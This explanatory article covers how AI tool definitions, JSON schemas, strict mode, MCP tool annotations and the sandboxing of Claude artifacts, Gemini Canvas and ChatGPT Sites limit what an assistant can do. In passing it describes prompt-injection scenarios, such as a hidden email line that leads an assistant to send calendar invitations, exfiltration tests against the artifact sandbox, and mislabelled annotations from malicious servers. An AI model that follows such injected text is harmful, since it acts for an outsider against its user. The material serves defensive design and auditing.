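# Tool definitions, sandboxed API access and storage in AI assistants: how they specify what an assistant may do, and how they are audited

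## What is a tool definition, and who carries out the call?

A tool definition is a short machine-readable description of an operation that an AI assistant can request from other software, such as searching the web, reading a file or adding an event to a calendar. It has a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which formally describes the arguments that a request may contain. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude need these definitions because a language model, the component that writes their answers, only produces text. Without tools, a model can explain how to book a meeting but cannot book one. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the user then has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email, following a list on the screen one step at a time.

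In function calling, a model writes a structured request for a tool and other software carries it out. That software is the host, the program around the model that gives it the tool definitions, receives its calls and arranges for them to be run. The ChatGPT app is a host, and so is a customer-service bot that a shop builds on a rented model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page in the developer documentation for the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own."

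### One call from start to finish

A made-up calendar tool will do as an example. In the format that Anthropic uses, its whole definition might read:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Adds one event to the user's calendar. Use only when the user asks for a new event.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": { "type": "string" },
      "start": { "type": "string", "description": "Local time, e.g. 2026-10-05T09:30" },
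      "minutes": { "type": "integer" },
      "visibility": { "type": "string", "enum": ["private", "public"] },
      "invitees": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
    },
    "required": ["title", "start"]
  }
}
```

The definition is written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The part under `input_schema` follows JSON Schema, a public standard for specifying what such data may contain. This schema requires a title and a start time. The length, if given, must be a whole number, and the visibility must be one of two words. OpenAI calls the same part `parameters`.

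Suppose a user asks the assistant to put lunch with Ana in the calendar for Monday at one and to invite her at ana@example.com. The host sends the model that message, the tool definition, and the system prompt, which is text that the product's developer places before the conversation. The definition also reaches the model as text. OpenAI's function-calling guide says that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, inserts the definitions into the system message in a syntax the models were trained on, and bills them as input. Anthropic's *Define tools* says that Claude's API likewise builds a system prompt from the definitions and the developer's instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation, in October 2025 that prompt began with the words "In this environment you have access to a set of tools".

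In place of an answer, the model then writes:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "create_event",
  "input": {
    "title": "Lunch with Ana",
    "start": "2026-10-12T13:00",
    "invitees": ["ana@example.com"]
  }
}
```

The model has stopped, and the host has a piece of text containing a tool's name and some arguments. The calendar has not changed yet. The host looks up the name, checks the arguments and runs whatever code the developer has attached to that name.

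The developer decides how carefully the host does this. In *Function calling using LLMs*, Prakash (2025) builds a shopping assistant whose host recognises exactly three function names (a product search, a product lookup and a clarifying question) and checks each call against them in ordinary conditional code. He warns against using Python's `eval`, which executes any string as code, as a shortcut, because an attacker who can steer the model might then run their own code. An early version of his own sample nevertheless passes the model's argument string through `eval`, a vulnerability that nobody would find by reading only the three tool definitions.

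Suppose the arguments pass. The host adds the event and labels the outcome with the identifier of the call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_01",
  "content": "Event evt_583 created. Invitation sent to ana@example.com."
}
```

The host sends this result to the model in a new request, along with the earlier messages and the model's call, and the model writes either a reply to the user or another call. Anthropic describes this as a loop that the developer's application repeats as long as the model stops to use a tool. The host can return errors to the model in the same way. If the date had been in the past, the calendar code could have returned an error message as the result, and the model could have corrected the call and tried again.

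### What the model reads and what software enforces

The model reads the whole definition, but software can only enforce the name and the schema, not the description. For example, the calendar tool's description limits its use to cases where the user asks for a new event. A well-trained model will usually follow this instruction, but no program checks whether the user asked.

Even a schema limits what a model can write only if some program enforces it. By default, OpenAI's models follow a schema on a best-effort basis, and OpenAI recommends that developers always turn on strict mode, which makes the match reliable. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that Claude writes its output in tokens, each a word or part of one, and that strict mode blocks any token that would make the call invalid. Claude then cannot write "everyone" as an event's visibility if the schema does not allow that value.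 OpenAI's strict mode also requires the schema to forbid undeclared fields and mark every declared field as required, so an optional field is given an empty value instead of being left out. Without strict mode, the host or the tool's own code has to catch invalid calls.

A valid call can still contain a value that the model guessed. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, the model may fill in the required location with New York. As a partial remedy, OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in anything the software already knows. If a user opens a refund tool from a particular order, the host can attach the order number in code, so the tool needs no argument for it. Similarly, the calendar tool above has no field for whose calendar to write to. The host decides that, and the model cannot change it through the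 call.

The host can also control calls in ways that the definition does not show. It can force a call, forbid all calls, or limit the model to some of the tools whose definitions it has read. It can also defer a tool, which means loading its definition only when the model searches for it. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions and recommends deferral for large collections. The list of tools in a prompt can therefore include some that the model is not allowed to call, or omit some that it could load by searching.

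### Who runs the code and who holds the keys

Most tools run in the developer's own software. Anthropic says this class accounts for the "vast majority" of tool use on its platform. The developer writes the schema, runs the code and returns the result, and Claude never receives the code. If the calendar service requires a password or an access token (a string that proves a user has granted access), the developer's application holds and presents it, and the model does not need to see it. For a few common operations, such as running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser, Anthropic publishes the definition and trains Claude on it, but the developer's software still executes every call. A reader may therefore be able to tell from a familiar tool name who wrote the definition, but not whose machine the call could affect.

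Other tools run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching, code execution and tool search this way, and the developer only has to enable them. Several searches can run before the developer's application receives a response, which includes a record of each call. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a special prefix on the identifiers that distinguishes these records. The developer needs only the key for the model's API, because Anthropic handles any credentials the search service requires. The developer has less control over these tools, however, and can filter web domains in advance but cannot insert a check between a call and its execution.

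The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that lets third parties supply tools. A server publishes the tools, and any compatible host can offer them to a model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates one client for each server to handle that connection. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets the tool definitions back. When the model writes a call, the client forwards it as `tools/call` and the server runs it, on the user's computer or on a remote machine. The conversation stays with the host, and the server should receive only the context it needs.

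An MCP definition has the same three parts as the calendar example, plus optional ones such as tool annotations, which are labels that make claims about a tool's effect, for example that it only reads data. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. It also requires servers to validate every input and control access. It only recommends that hosts show the user the arguments before sending them, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and make sure a person can refuse. The November 2025 edition of the specification acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so whether a product asks before it sends an invitation depends on its developers.

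Under MCP, the host's client presents its authorisation to the server with each request, and the server holds any credentials it needs for the system behind it, such as a database password. The server may tailor its list of tools to the client's authorisation, so that a user with read-only rights sees no tool for deleting. Some tools return a reference for the model to use in later calls, such as the number of a shopping basket. The specification treats this reference as a name, not as proof of permission, and advises servers that authenticate their callers to check the caller's rights each time the reference is used. A server on the user's own machine ordinarily runs under the user's account and can reach whatever the user can, unless it runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts access to files and the network.

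### From plugins to a shared protocol

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. A company published a description of its API, and the model used it to call the service. That June, OpenAI added function calling to its own API, so that any developer could give a model descriptions of functions and get structured arguments back. OpenAI wound plugins down in 2024, but function calling spread to the other large providers. Developers still had to connect each service to each product separately, so Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 as a common way to connect them (Model Context Protocol, *One Year of MCP*, 2025). Prakash's shopping assistant, which doesn't use MCP, has three functions fixed in its code, which makes it hard to extend but comparatively easy to secure. A host that uses MCP can instead get the list of tools from a server at run time,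 and whoever runs the server controls that list.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol specification is 2026-07-28, named after its release date. It includes a rule that ties a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth release and reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, though such counts include automated installs and are a poor guide to the number of users. The main change is that servers no longer keep a session open with each client, and every request carries its own version and capabilities. This also makes tools easier to inspect, because a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to the next, although it may still vary with the caller's authorisation and change over time (Model Context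 Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The maintainers are aiming to release the next version on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

### Ability, access and documents

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a hidden line in an email that an assistant is summarising might lead the model to invite a stranger to next week's board meeting. The sender would then have used the calendar without holding a credential for it. Under the principle of least privilege, a system should have only the access its current task needs. An assistant that follows this principle has no calendar tool while it summarises email, so the hidden line cannot make it send a calendar invitation.

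The hidden line would be just as persuasive to the model in that second case. Only the product around the model differs, so it helps to distinguish what a model is able to do, what a product lets it do, and what it may do according to the product's documents. Claude can write a well-formed request to delete a calendar event whether or not anyone has given it a tool for that. Whether the event is deleted depends on the host, the code behind the tool and the credential that the code presents. A calendar token may well cover deletion even where the developer has defined only `create_event`. The tool definition is one of the product's documents, along with the system prompt and the help pages. Unlike a help page, it is used directly by the model, so an error in it can change what the assistant does rather than just mislead a reader. The definition is good evidence of what a developer meant to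 offer, but much weaker evidence of what the code and credentials behind it can reach.

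## What does a schema permit, and what does it leave unsaid?

An input schema defines the set of calls that a tool accepts from a model. The smallest useful set contains a single call. For a tool with no parameters, such as a clock, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends the schema `{"type": "object", "additionalProperties": false}`, which accepts only an empty object, so the model decides only whether to check the time. The shorter schema `{"type": "object"}` is easy to mistake for this one when skimming, but it accepts an object with any fields.

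### What each keyword adds or removes

A type excludes values of the wrong kind. In the calendar tool from the previous section, `minutes` must be an integer, which rules out "an hour" and 37.5 but still allows minus 30 and half a million. An enumeration, written `enum`, lists every permitted value. OpenAI's function-calling guide advises developers to use enumerations and object structure to "make invalid states unrepresentable". It gives the example of a light switch with two yes-or-no fields, `on` and `off`. That schema accepts four combinations, including on and off at once. A single yes-or-no field allows only two calls, both of which make sense.

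Marking a field as required rules out calls that omit it, while each optional field doubles the number of shapes a call can take. The calendar tool has three optional fields, so its calls can take eight shapes, from just a title and start time to an event that also has a length, a visibility and a guest list. Requiring more fields makes calls more uniform, but it doesn't make the tool less powerful, and it can lead a model to guess values the user never gave.

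Adding the keyword `default` to an optional field doesn't change which calls are valid, only what a call does when it omits the field. If `visibility` defaults to public, a call that leaves it out makes the event visible to anyone. In JSON Schema, `default` is only documentation, so the tool's own code has to fill in the value and may well use a different one.

JSON Schema allows undeclared fields unless the schema sets `additionalProperties: false`, so omitting that setting makes the schema shorter but more permissive.

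### Two messaging tools compared

Suppose a company wants its assistant to pass messages to colleagues. A developer in a hurry might give a tool named `send_message` this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "recipient": { "type": "string" },
    "body": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["recipient", "body"]
}
```

A more careful developer might build `send_team_message` instead:

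```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "recipient": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["sales@example.com", "support@example.com", "billing@example.com"]
    },
    "body": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["recipient", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`send_team_message` allows three possible recipients. `send_message` allows an unlimited number, because its schema accepts a string and sets no maximum length. Even if the company's mail software accepted only ten lowercase letters followed by `@example.com`, there would be 26¹⁰ possible addresses, or about 141 trillion. The schema also accepts an empty string, the words "the whole company" and a journalist's address.

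The ban on undeclared fields matters as much as the enumeration. Suppose the careful developer had listed the three addresses but forgotten to set `additionalProperties` to `false`. A call could then name the billing team as the recipient and add a `bcc` field with an outside address. If the tool's code reads only the two declared fields, the extra field has no effect. If it passes the whole object to a mail library that supports `bcc`, the outside address receives a copy, even though the call satisfied the enumeration.

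A pattern can allow more than a list of three addresses but less than every possible string. The pattern `^[a-z]+@example\.com$` accepts any address made of lowercase letters at the company's domain. The `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and end of the string, because JSON Schema otherwise accepts a string if the pattern matches any part of it. Without the `$`, an address at `example.com.attacker.net` would pass.

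Both tools accept any text as the body, so each permits an unlimited number of possible calls, including one that sends a confidential report to the billing team. The three addresses may also reach more than three readers. `support@example.com` may be a mailing list with two hundred subscribers, or it may forward everything to a contractor, and the schema doesn't change when someone new joins the list.

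### A short schema with a large action space

Here is a complete definition for another made-up tool:

```json
{
  "name": "execute_command",
  "description": "Runs a shell command and returns its output.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "command": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["command"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The shell tool's schema accepts any command, even though it looks tidier than the calendar tool's, with one required field and no others allowed. Commands that use `ls` to list files, `rm -r` to delete a folder or `curl` to send a file to a remote server are all equally valid. The action space, meaning the set of actions an assistant can take with the tools and access it has, therefore depends almost entirely on where the command runs. In an empty sandbox with no network connection, the assistant can do calculations and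 edit temporary files. On a developer's laptop, the same definition may give it access to the developer's documents, saved passwords and any company server the laptop is logged in to.

OpenAI's guide includes a tool named `code_exec`, whose entire description is "Executes arbitrary Python code." It is what OpenAI calls a custom tool, which takes free text and has no schema. The Model Context Protocol specification includes `execute_sql`, which runs SQL database commands and takes two plain strings, a region and a query. The query might read one row or delete a table. Whether the deletion succeeds depends on the rights of the database account the tool uses.

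A developer can use a schema to give a model narrower access to a database. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) includes a sample tool named `query` that allows one table (`orders`), seven columns and six comparison operators. If the host builds the database command safely from those parts, no valid call can delete anything or read the customers table. However, the list of allowed columns applies only to what a query returns, and the column it filters on can be any string. If the orders table also held customers' phone numbers and the host made no check of its own, a model could filter on a guessed phone number and tell from the number of results whether the guess was right. A tool's free-text fields, and what the software does with each of them, are a better guide to what the tool can reach than the length of its schema.

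Free-text input can also be restricted. OpenAI lets developers attach a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are accepted, to a custom tool. One of OpenAI's example grammars accepts only dates and times in a single format. A grammar for shell commands could accept only `git status` and `git diff`, which show a programmer's recent changes, but what those commands do would still depend on the machine.

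### How strict mode enforces a schema

Strict mode uses constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. OpenAI explained in 2024 that its system first converts the schema into a grammar. After each token, the system determines which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of the others to zero. If a schema requires an object with a number named `value`, an opening brace is valid at the start. Once the model has written `{"val`, the software cannot pick another opening brace because it would break the grammar.

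Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*, and let *V* be the set of tokens the grammar allows. Constrained decoding picks each token *t* in *V* with probability *p*(*t*) divided by the sum of *p* over *V*, and never picks any other token.

OpenAI first trained its August 2024 model to follow complex schemas, which it matched 93% of the time on OpenAI's own benchmark. Adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Anthropic announced a public beta of structured outputs for Claude in November 2025 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*) and made them generally available in February 2026.

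A valid call can still be wrong. Suppose a user asks the assistant to message Ana, whose address is not among the three on the list, and the model starts a call to `send_team_message` anyway. For simplicity, assume each address is one token and the model gives Ana's address a probability of 90%, sales 6%, support 3% and billing 1%. Under the formula, strict mode removes Ana's address and rescales the rest, so the message goes to sales with a probability of 60%, support 30% and billing 10%. Without strict mode, the model would probably have written Ana's address, a check in the host would have rejected it, and the model could have told the user about the problem. A well-trained model ought to tell the user before it starts the call, but the schema doesn't require it to.

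OpenAI lists as a limitation of its method that a value can fit the schema and still be wrong. Anthropic illustrates strict mode with a booking tool that always receives the number 2 and never the word "two". This helps the programmer, but no schema can check whether two people are travelling.

#### Which parts of a schema strict mode covers

Providers enforce only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the features Claude's strict mode supports, including the basic types, enumerations, required fields, simple patterns, and formats such as dates and email addresses. Strict mode does not support minimum or maximum values for numbers, length limits for strings, or recursive schemas, which refer to themselves. OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes a recursive schema that its API accepted, so the supported subset varies by provider. Anthropic returns an error for an unsupported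 feature. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, does the same, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*.

Since its July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let a server use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema. A server can therefore publish a refund tool with a maximum of 50 dollars, a limit that Claude's strict mode cannot enforce. The helpers for structured answers in Anthropic's software kits face the same restriction. Most of them move the unsupported limit from the schema to the field's description. Some then check the finished output against the original limit, but at least one does not. Without that check, the limit is only an instruction, which the model may not follow. A developer can instead list the permitted numbers, as Anthropic does for 1 to 10 passengers in a sample flight-search tool.

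A product with many tools may also be unable to make all of them strict. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools in one request, with at most 24 optional parameters across them, and suggests keeping strict mode for tools where an invalid call would cause real problems. If a developer leaves out OpenAI's `strict` setting, the newer Responses API tries to convert the schema into a strict one and falls back to best effort if it can't, while the older Chat Completions API stays with best effort. A copy of the tool definition alone may therefore not show whether its schema was enforced.

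Even in strict mode, the output may break the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before finishing, as both Anthropic and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warn. Claude may also change the capitalisation of an enumerated value, so Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing values and to avoid options that differ only in capitalisation.

Long enumerations can also create a privacy problem. Anthropic caches compiled schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, separately from messages and without the same protection for health data. It forbids protected health information in schemas. A clinic that wanted to limit its assistant to existing patients could not list their names in the schema and would have to check the name in its own code.

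### What an input schema does not state

Even a strictly enforced schema covers only a small part of what someone needs to know before approving a call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call by seven elements: the chain of people and systems on whose authority it happens, the operation, its target, the arguments, the scope of what the user delegated, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. An input schema mainly fixes the form of the arguments. The tool's name may suggest the operation, and an argument may identify the target. The other elements come from outside the schema. The paper argues that a valid credential isn't enough to authorize a call, because an assistant can hold one and still lack permission for the particular action.

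The calendar tool shows how much is missing in practice:

- **Side effects.** The `invitees` field is a list of strings. Nothing in the schema shows that filling it in sends email to those people.
- **Credentials.** The schema does not identify the account that the tool uses, or what else that account can do.
- **Data retention.** The calendar service may keep event titles for a week or for ten years.
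- **Cost.** One call may be free, or the service may charge for each invitation.
- **Reversibility.** Someone can delete an event, but nobody can make Ana forget that she read the invitation.
- **Recipients of the output.** The tool's result went back to the model with Ana's address in it, and so to whichever company runs the model.

Some of this could appear elsewhere in a Model Context Protocol (MCP) definition. A server may add an output schema, which describes the form of the result. The MCP specification gives the example of a user list that returns a name and an email address for each person. The output schema shows what kind of data the tool returns, but not who will see it. In one case the input schema does show who else might see an argument: a server can mark a field for the client to copy into the header of its web request, where network equipment can read it and use it to route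 the request. The specification advises developers not to mark passwords or personal data this way.

### Descriptions as policy that nothing enforces

Developers fill most of these gaps in the description. For example, the MCP specification recommends that the description of a tool for creating a shopping basket include the server's retention policy, such as expiry after 24 hours without activity, so that the model can take it into account. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. If the intern would have questions, the developer should add the answers to the prompt. Descriptions written to this standard can read like an office handbook, with rules about which customers to contact and when to ask a manager.

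This guidance is worth writing because models follow much of it, but the grammar behind strict mode does not depend on it, as Anthropic's caching shows. Anthropic has to compile a new grammar when a developer changes the structure of a schema, but keeps using the cached one when only a name or description changes. If a developer replaced "Never write to anyone outside the company" with "Write to anyone you like", strict mode would still block the same tokens.

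If the description of `send_message` tells the model to write only to sales, support and billing, the intention is the same as in `send_team_message`, and the two tools may usually behave identically. But a hidden instruction in an email could persuade the model to disregard the description, while it could not add a fourth address to an enumeration that the software enforces. Someone reading a product's tool definitions should therefore check whether each rule is in the schema or only in the prose, even if the prose is accurate.

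Some rules cannot move into the schema. The rule "Use only when the user asks for a new event" depends on the conversation, which JSON Schema cannot refer to. To enforce such a rule, the host needs its own check, such as a confirmation button.

### Tool annotations in MCP

MCP's March 2025 revision added tool annotations to give servers a standard way to describe what their tools do. A client can process these annotations without interpreting prose. There are four true-or-false annotations, plus a display title. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for one of the protocol's software kits, defines the four and gives the value a client should assume when one is missing. The last column below draws on examples from the project's March post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026).

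| Annotation | What "true" claims | Assumed if missing | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not create, change or delete data in any system | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, and not just add things | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
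| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, such as the web | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

An honest developer would label the calendar tool as not read-only, not destructive, not idempotent (two identical calls create two events) and open-world (it can write to anybody). `send_message` would get the same four labels. It would count as non-destructive because a message only adds something, even though the sender may be unable to take it back. The annotations therefore cover whether an action is destructive, but not whether it is irreversible. A web search can also be honestly labeled read-only while its query sends details from a private conversation to another company. The open-world label points to that risk, but what counts as "external" depends on the deployment. According to the Model Context Protocol post, it might mean anything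 beyond the user's machine, or anything beyond the corporate network.

None of the four labels covers credentials, retention or cost, and nothing ensures that the labels are accurate. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. This is why the specification has a rule against trusting annotations by default. The Model Context Protocol reference page adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

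When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal for tool annotations, he thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. The cautious defaults strengthen this objection, because a client that follows them already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to the outside world. An unknown server's labels can therefore only repeat those defaults or lead the client to be less careful, which is unsafe if the server is malicious.

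The case for annotations is much stronger where the client has a reason to trust the server. A company that runs its own MCP servers can let an assistant look up meetings without asking but require confirmation before it deletes one. It can also block open-world tools in any session that has read private data. Software that enforces such policies can combine the labels with other evidence, so one wrong label doesn't necessarily defeat it. There is some demand for simple restrictions of this kind: about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, which the March post describes as the closest existing equivalent to filtering tools by annotation.

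When the post appeared, many servers had no annotations, and clients differed in how strictly they applied the defaults. Most clients treated any installed server as trusted, whether it came from the user's employer or the user had found it online an hour earlier. No MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts. Developers of autonomous agents tended to see confirmations as a hindrance and relied on sandboxes, while large companies wanted more labels than the protocol had.

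The post counted five open proposals for further annotations or related features, including labels for secrets and for unsafe output. The Tool Annotations Interest Group counts six in its charter on the Model Context Protocol site. The maintainers suggest asking, among other questions, whether each proposal is a hint or a contract. They argue that if a label is valuable only when it is true, the guarantee belongs in the authorisation layer, the connection or the software that runs the tool. `readOnlyHint` comes close to failing this test, since a client that skips a confirmation because of it relies on the claim being true. In an audit, the label is evidence of what the server's developer claims, so an auditor has to inspect the tool's code and permissions to determine whether it only reads data.

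## What can apps built inside an assistant reach and remember?

An artifact is a document or small web app that an assistant creates and displays beside the conversation. Suppose Ana asks Claude for an app in which her team can vote on where to have lunch. Claude writes the code once, and the code then runs in the browser of everyone who opens the app, without a model deciding what it does next. A tool definition lists what a model can request, but the lunch app's requests come from its code, possibly months after the conversation ended. What the app can reach depends on the browser, the functions Anthropic offers to the code, and the accounts of the people who use the app.

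### How the browser confines an artifact

Claude displays an artifact in an iframe, a frame that shows one web page inside another. Browsers separate pages by origin, which is roughly the site's name in the web address, and code from one origin can't read the cookies or stored data of another. *Inside Claude Artifacts*, which reports tests by the firm Pluto Security from mid-2026, found that every artifact on the web had its own origin, separate from claude.ai. The lunch app therefore can't read Ana's other artifacts or her conversations, even though the app and the conversations are both on her screen.

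An iframe can also have a `sandbox` attribute, which in its strictest form blocks scripts, forms, pop-up windows and downloads. The product's developers then re-enable what they need. Artifacts need scripts to work, so developers have to allow them. Claude's viewer blocks any download that an artifact starts by itself. Pluto Security found that the viewer also denied access to the camera, the microphone and the user's location.

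The network limits come from a content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that a server sends along with a web page and that the browser enforces. Pluto Security recorded the policy on Claude's artifacts, which included these rules:

| Rule | What it governs | Effect on an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| `connect-src 'self'` | Requests that code makes while it runs | Only the artifact's own origin can receive them |
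| `form-action 'self'` | Where a form can send its contents | The same |
| `script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' 'unsafe-eval' blob:` | Which scripts can run | Any script inside the artifact runs, but none from other sites |
| `object-src 'none'` | Embedded plug-in content | Blocked |
| `webrtc 'block'` | Direct connections between browsers | Blocked |

The policy allows a wide range of code to run but strictly limits which servers that code can contact. Pluto Security tested these limits with an artifact that tried to send data to the firm's own server in five ways, including an ordinary request, a WebSocket (a connection that stays open) and an image address. The browser blocked all five, and the server received nothing. This test is better evidence than the policy's text alone, though it covers only those five routes.

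Anthropic has since loosened the policy, at least for artifacts from Claude Code, its programming assistant. When these artifacts launched in June 2026, they could not load outside scripts, fonts or stylesheets. According to Anthropic's *Share session output as artifacts*, they can now load fonts from Google and scripts from five public hosts of JavaScript libraries. Outside images remain blocked, and code running in an artifact can send requests only to the artifact's own origin and Google's font servers.

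Two of the script hosts, unpkg and jsDelivr, serve packages from npm, a public registry where anyone can publish code. One line in an artifact can therefore load thousands of lines written by a stranger, and someone who reads only the artifact won't see them. Unless that line specifies an exact version, the loaded code can change later. The policy still restricts where it can send data.

Claude Code can build an artifact from anything its session can reach, including a company's source code and the data in its connected tools. No network rule restricts what the artifact contains when Claude publishes it, so the browser will show any confidential figure in it to everyone with access.

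### How an app calls the model

In June 2025, Anthropic gave artifacts a function named `window.claude.complete()`, which let their code send prompts to Claude. Willison (2025), in *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude*, describes it as opening a hole in a strictly controlled sandbox. Simon Willison, a software developer, got Claude to reveal the instructions for the function and built a translation app with it. In the lunch app, the same call might look like this:

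```js
const prompt = "Suggest one place for lunch. Votes: " + JSON.stringify(votes);
const answer = await window.claude.complete(prompt);
```

The first line joins a fixed instruction and the team's votes into a single string. The second sends that string to Claude and waits. If Ana's colleague Ben uses the app, he has to sign in to his own Claude account before the prompt can run, and Anthropic charges the usage to him. Claude returns its answer as another string, which the app's code then displays, stores or puts into the next prompt.

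The function kept no record of earlier calls, so an app that held a conversation had to send the whole history each time. It also had no equivalent of strict mode. Anthropic instructed Claude to demand JSON emphatically, and suggested capital letters. Claude couldn't see errors in a running artifact, so Anthropic also instructed it to test its prompts beforehand in a separate tool for running code.

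Five weeks later, Anthropic added support for PDFs, images and other files. Willison (2025) worked out in *Reverse engineering some updates to Claude* that artifacts could now address requests to Anthropic's regular API. Their code called `api.anthropic.com` using `fetch()`, the browser's standard function for web requests. Inside artifacts, Anthropic had replaced that function with its own version, which sent the request to a proxy on claude.ai instead. The artifact needed no API key because Anthropic's servers handled the credentials. Willison confirmed the replacement by comparing the browser's description of `fetch` in an artifact with the one on other sites. The proxy was still returning errors when he wrote, so he hadn't seen a call succeed.

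When the artifact calls `fetch`, the browser contacts a different server from the one in the artifact's code, and it does so under the user's account even though the code contains no credential. An auditor who read only the code would be wrong about both the server and the account access.

Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* explains that, as of November 2026, artifacts can still call Claude without an API key. The usage counts against the plan of whoever is using the app, so sharing it costs the author nothing, however many people use it. A new artifact requests permission the first time it tries to use Claude. "Legacy" artifacts, made in chats before 16 September 2026, have a general setting instead.

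Ben lets the lunch app use Claude, but he doesn't approve individual prompts. The app's code generates them and may include text he never sees, such as comments from other voters. He can judge whether the app has any reason to use a model, but he'd have to read the code to know what the app uses the model for.

### Apps that act through the viewer's accounts

An artifact can also use services that its user has connected to Claude, such as Google Calendar, Slack or a custom MCP server. When the artifact first needs one, Claude lists the apps and tools involved and asks for approval. The user can turn individual tools off, and the choice carries over to later uses of that artifact. Artifacts can't use tools that require approval for each action, so a one-time approval can't replace those separate approvals.

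When publishing a Claude Code artifact, Claude declares which connectors (Anthropic's name for these connections to services) the artifact may call, and the artifact can't call any others. This declaration is much stronger than the MCP tool annotations in the previous section because software enforces it. Since version 2.1.265, Claude Code has also compared the declared tool names with those the connector offers, if the connector's tools are available in the session. It warns about mismatches and refuses to publish if no name matches.

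Every connector call runs under the account of the person viewing the artifact. If the lunch app shows free slots from a calendar, Ana sees hers and Ben sees his. If a button in the app posts the winner to Slack, the message comes from whoever clicks it. Claude.ai makes the call for the artifact, which never receives a credential. Pluto Security tested this with a colleague who had no calendar connected. He got a refusal and an invitation to connect his own account, and he could not access the author's calendar.

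This arrangement protects Ana's credentials, but not data that Claude collected while building the artifact. That data can come from MCP servers on Ana's computer, although the published artifact can't call them. The data becomes ordinary text in the artifact, and viewers can read it whatever their own permissions are.

Claude Code's approval rules follow a similar division. When Claude publishes a new artifact in response to a user's typed request, Claude Code normally doesn't ask the user to confirm unless the artifact declares connector calls or file downloads. The software can recognise these capabilities mechanically, but it would have to judge the artifact's text to know whether the artifact discloses a secret. New artifacts are visible only to their author until they are shared in a separate step.

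### Comparing Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT

Google offered similar apps slightly earlier. According to its release note of 20 May 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), apps in Canvas, Gemini's workspace for documents and code, could use Gemini, save data between sessions and share data among users. As with Claude, users have to sign in before an app can run prompts.

Google places more of the responsibility on users. Its *Canvas safety and security in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini creates a database for an app that needs one, but the app's creator can use another storage service instead. It also tells users to be careful if an app requests access to their camera or microphone, which Claude's artifacts can't use. Google's privacy notice, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, adds that a creator can save users' data elsewhere.

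What a Canvas app can do also varies with the account. In May 2025, people with business or education accounts couldn't share their Canvas creations, though they could open links from personal accounts, according to Google's *More ways to create with Canvas Gemini* (2025). A year later, Google's *Share chats, canvases, and generated media from the Gemini app* (2026) announced that business and education users could share snapshots through the same controls as Google Drive files. In Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for companies, apps have no persistent storage or database, according to Google's *Create documents, slides, and web apps in Canvas*. An audit report on Gemini Canvas therefore needs to give the type of account.

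OpenAI's version, launched in June 2026 as Codex Sites and now called ChatGPT Sites, is closer to ordinary web hosting. The launch documentation, *Sites*, describes a relational database for records, a separate store for files, and secrets, which are values such as passwords that the app can use without including them in its code. go9x's *What is ChatGPT Sites and How to Use It*, one user's account, describes storing an API key as a secret and choosing the model with another setting. The key's owner would pay for any prompts that visitors run in such an app.

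OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* describes tunnels, which connect a Site to a service on a company's private network, such as an inventory system. A Site can also host an MCP server that supplies new tools to ChatGPT, so a Site built in one conversation can provide tools for a later one.

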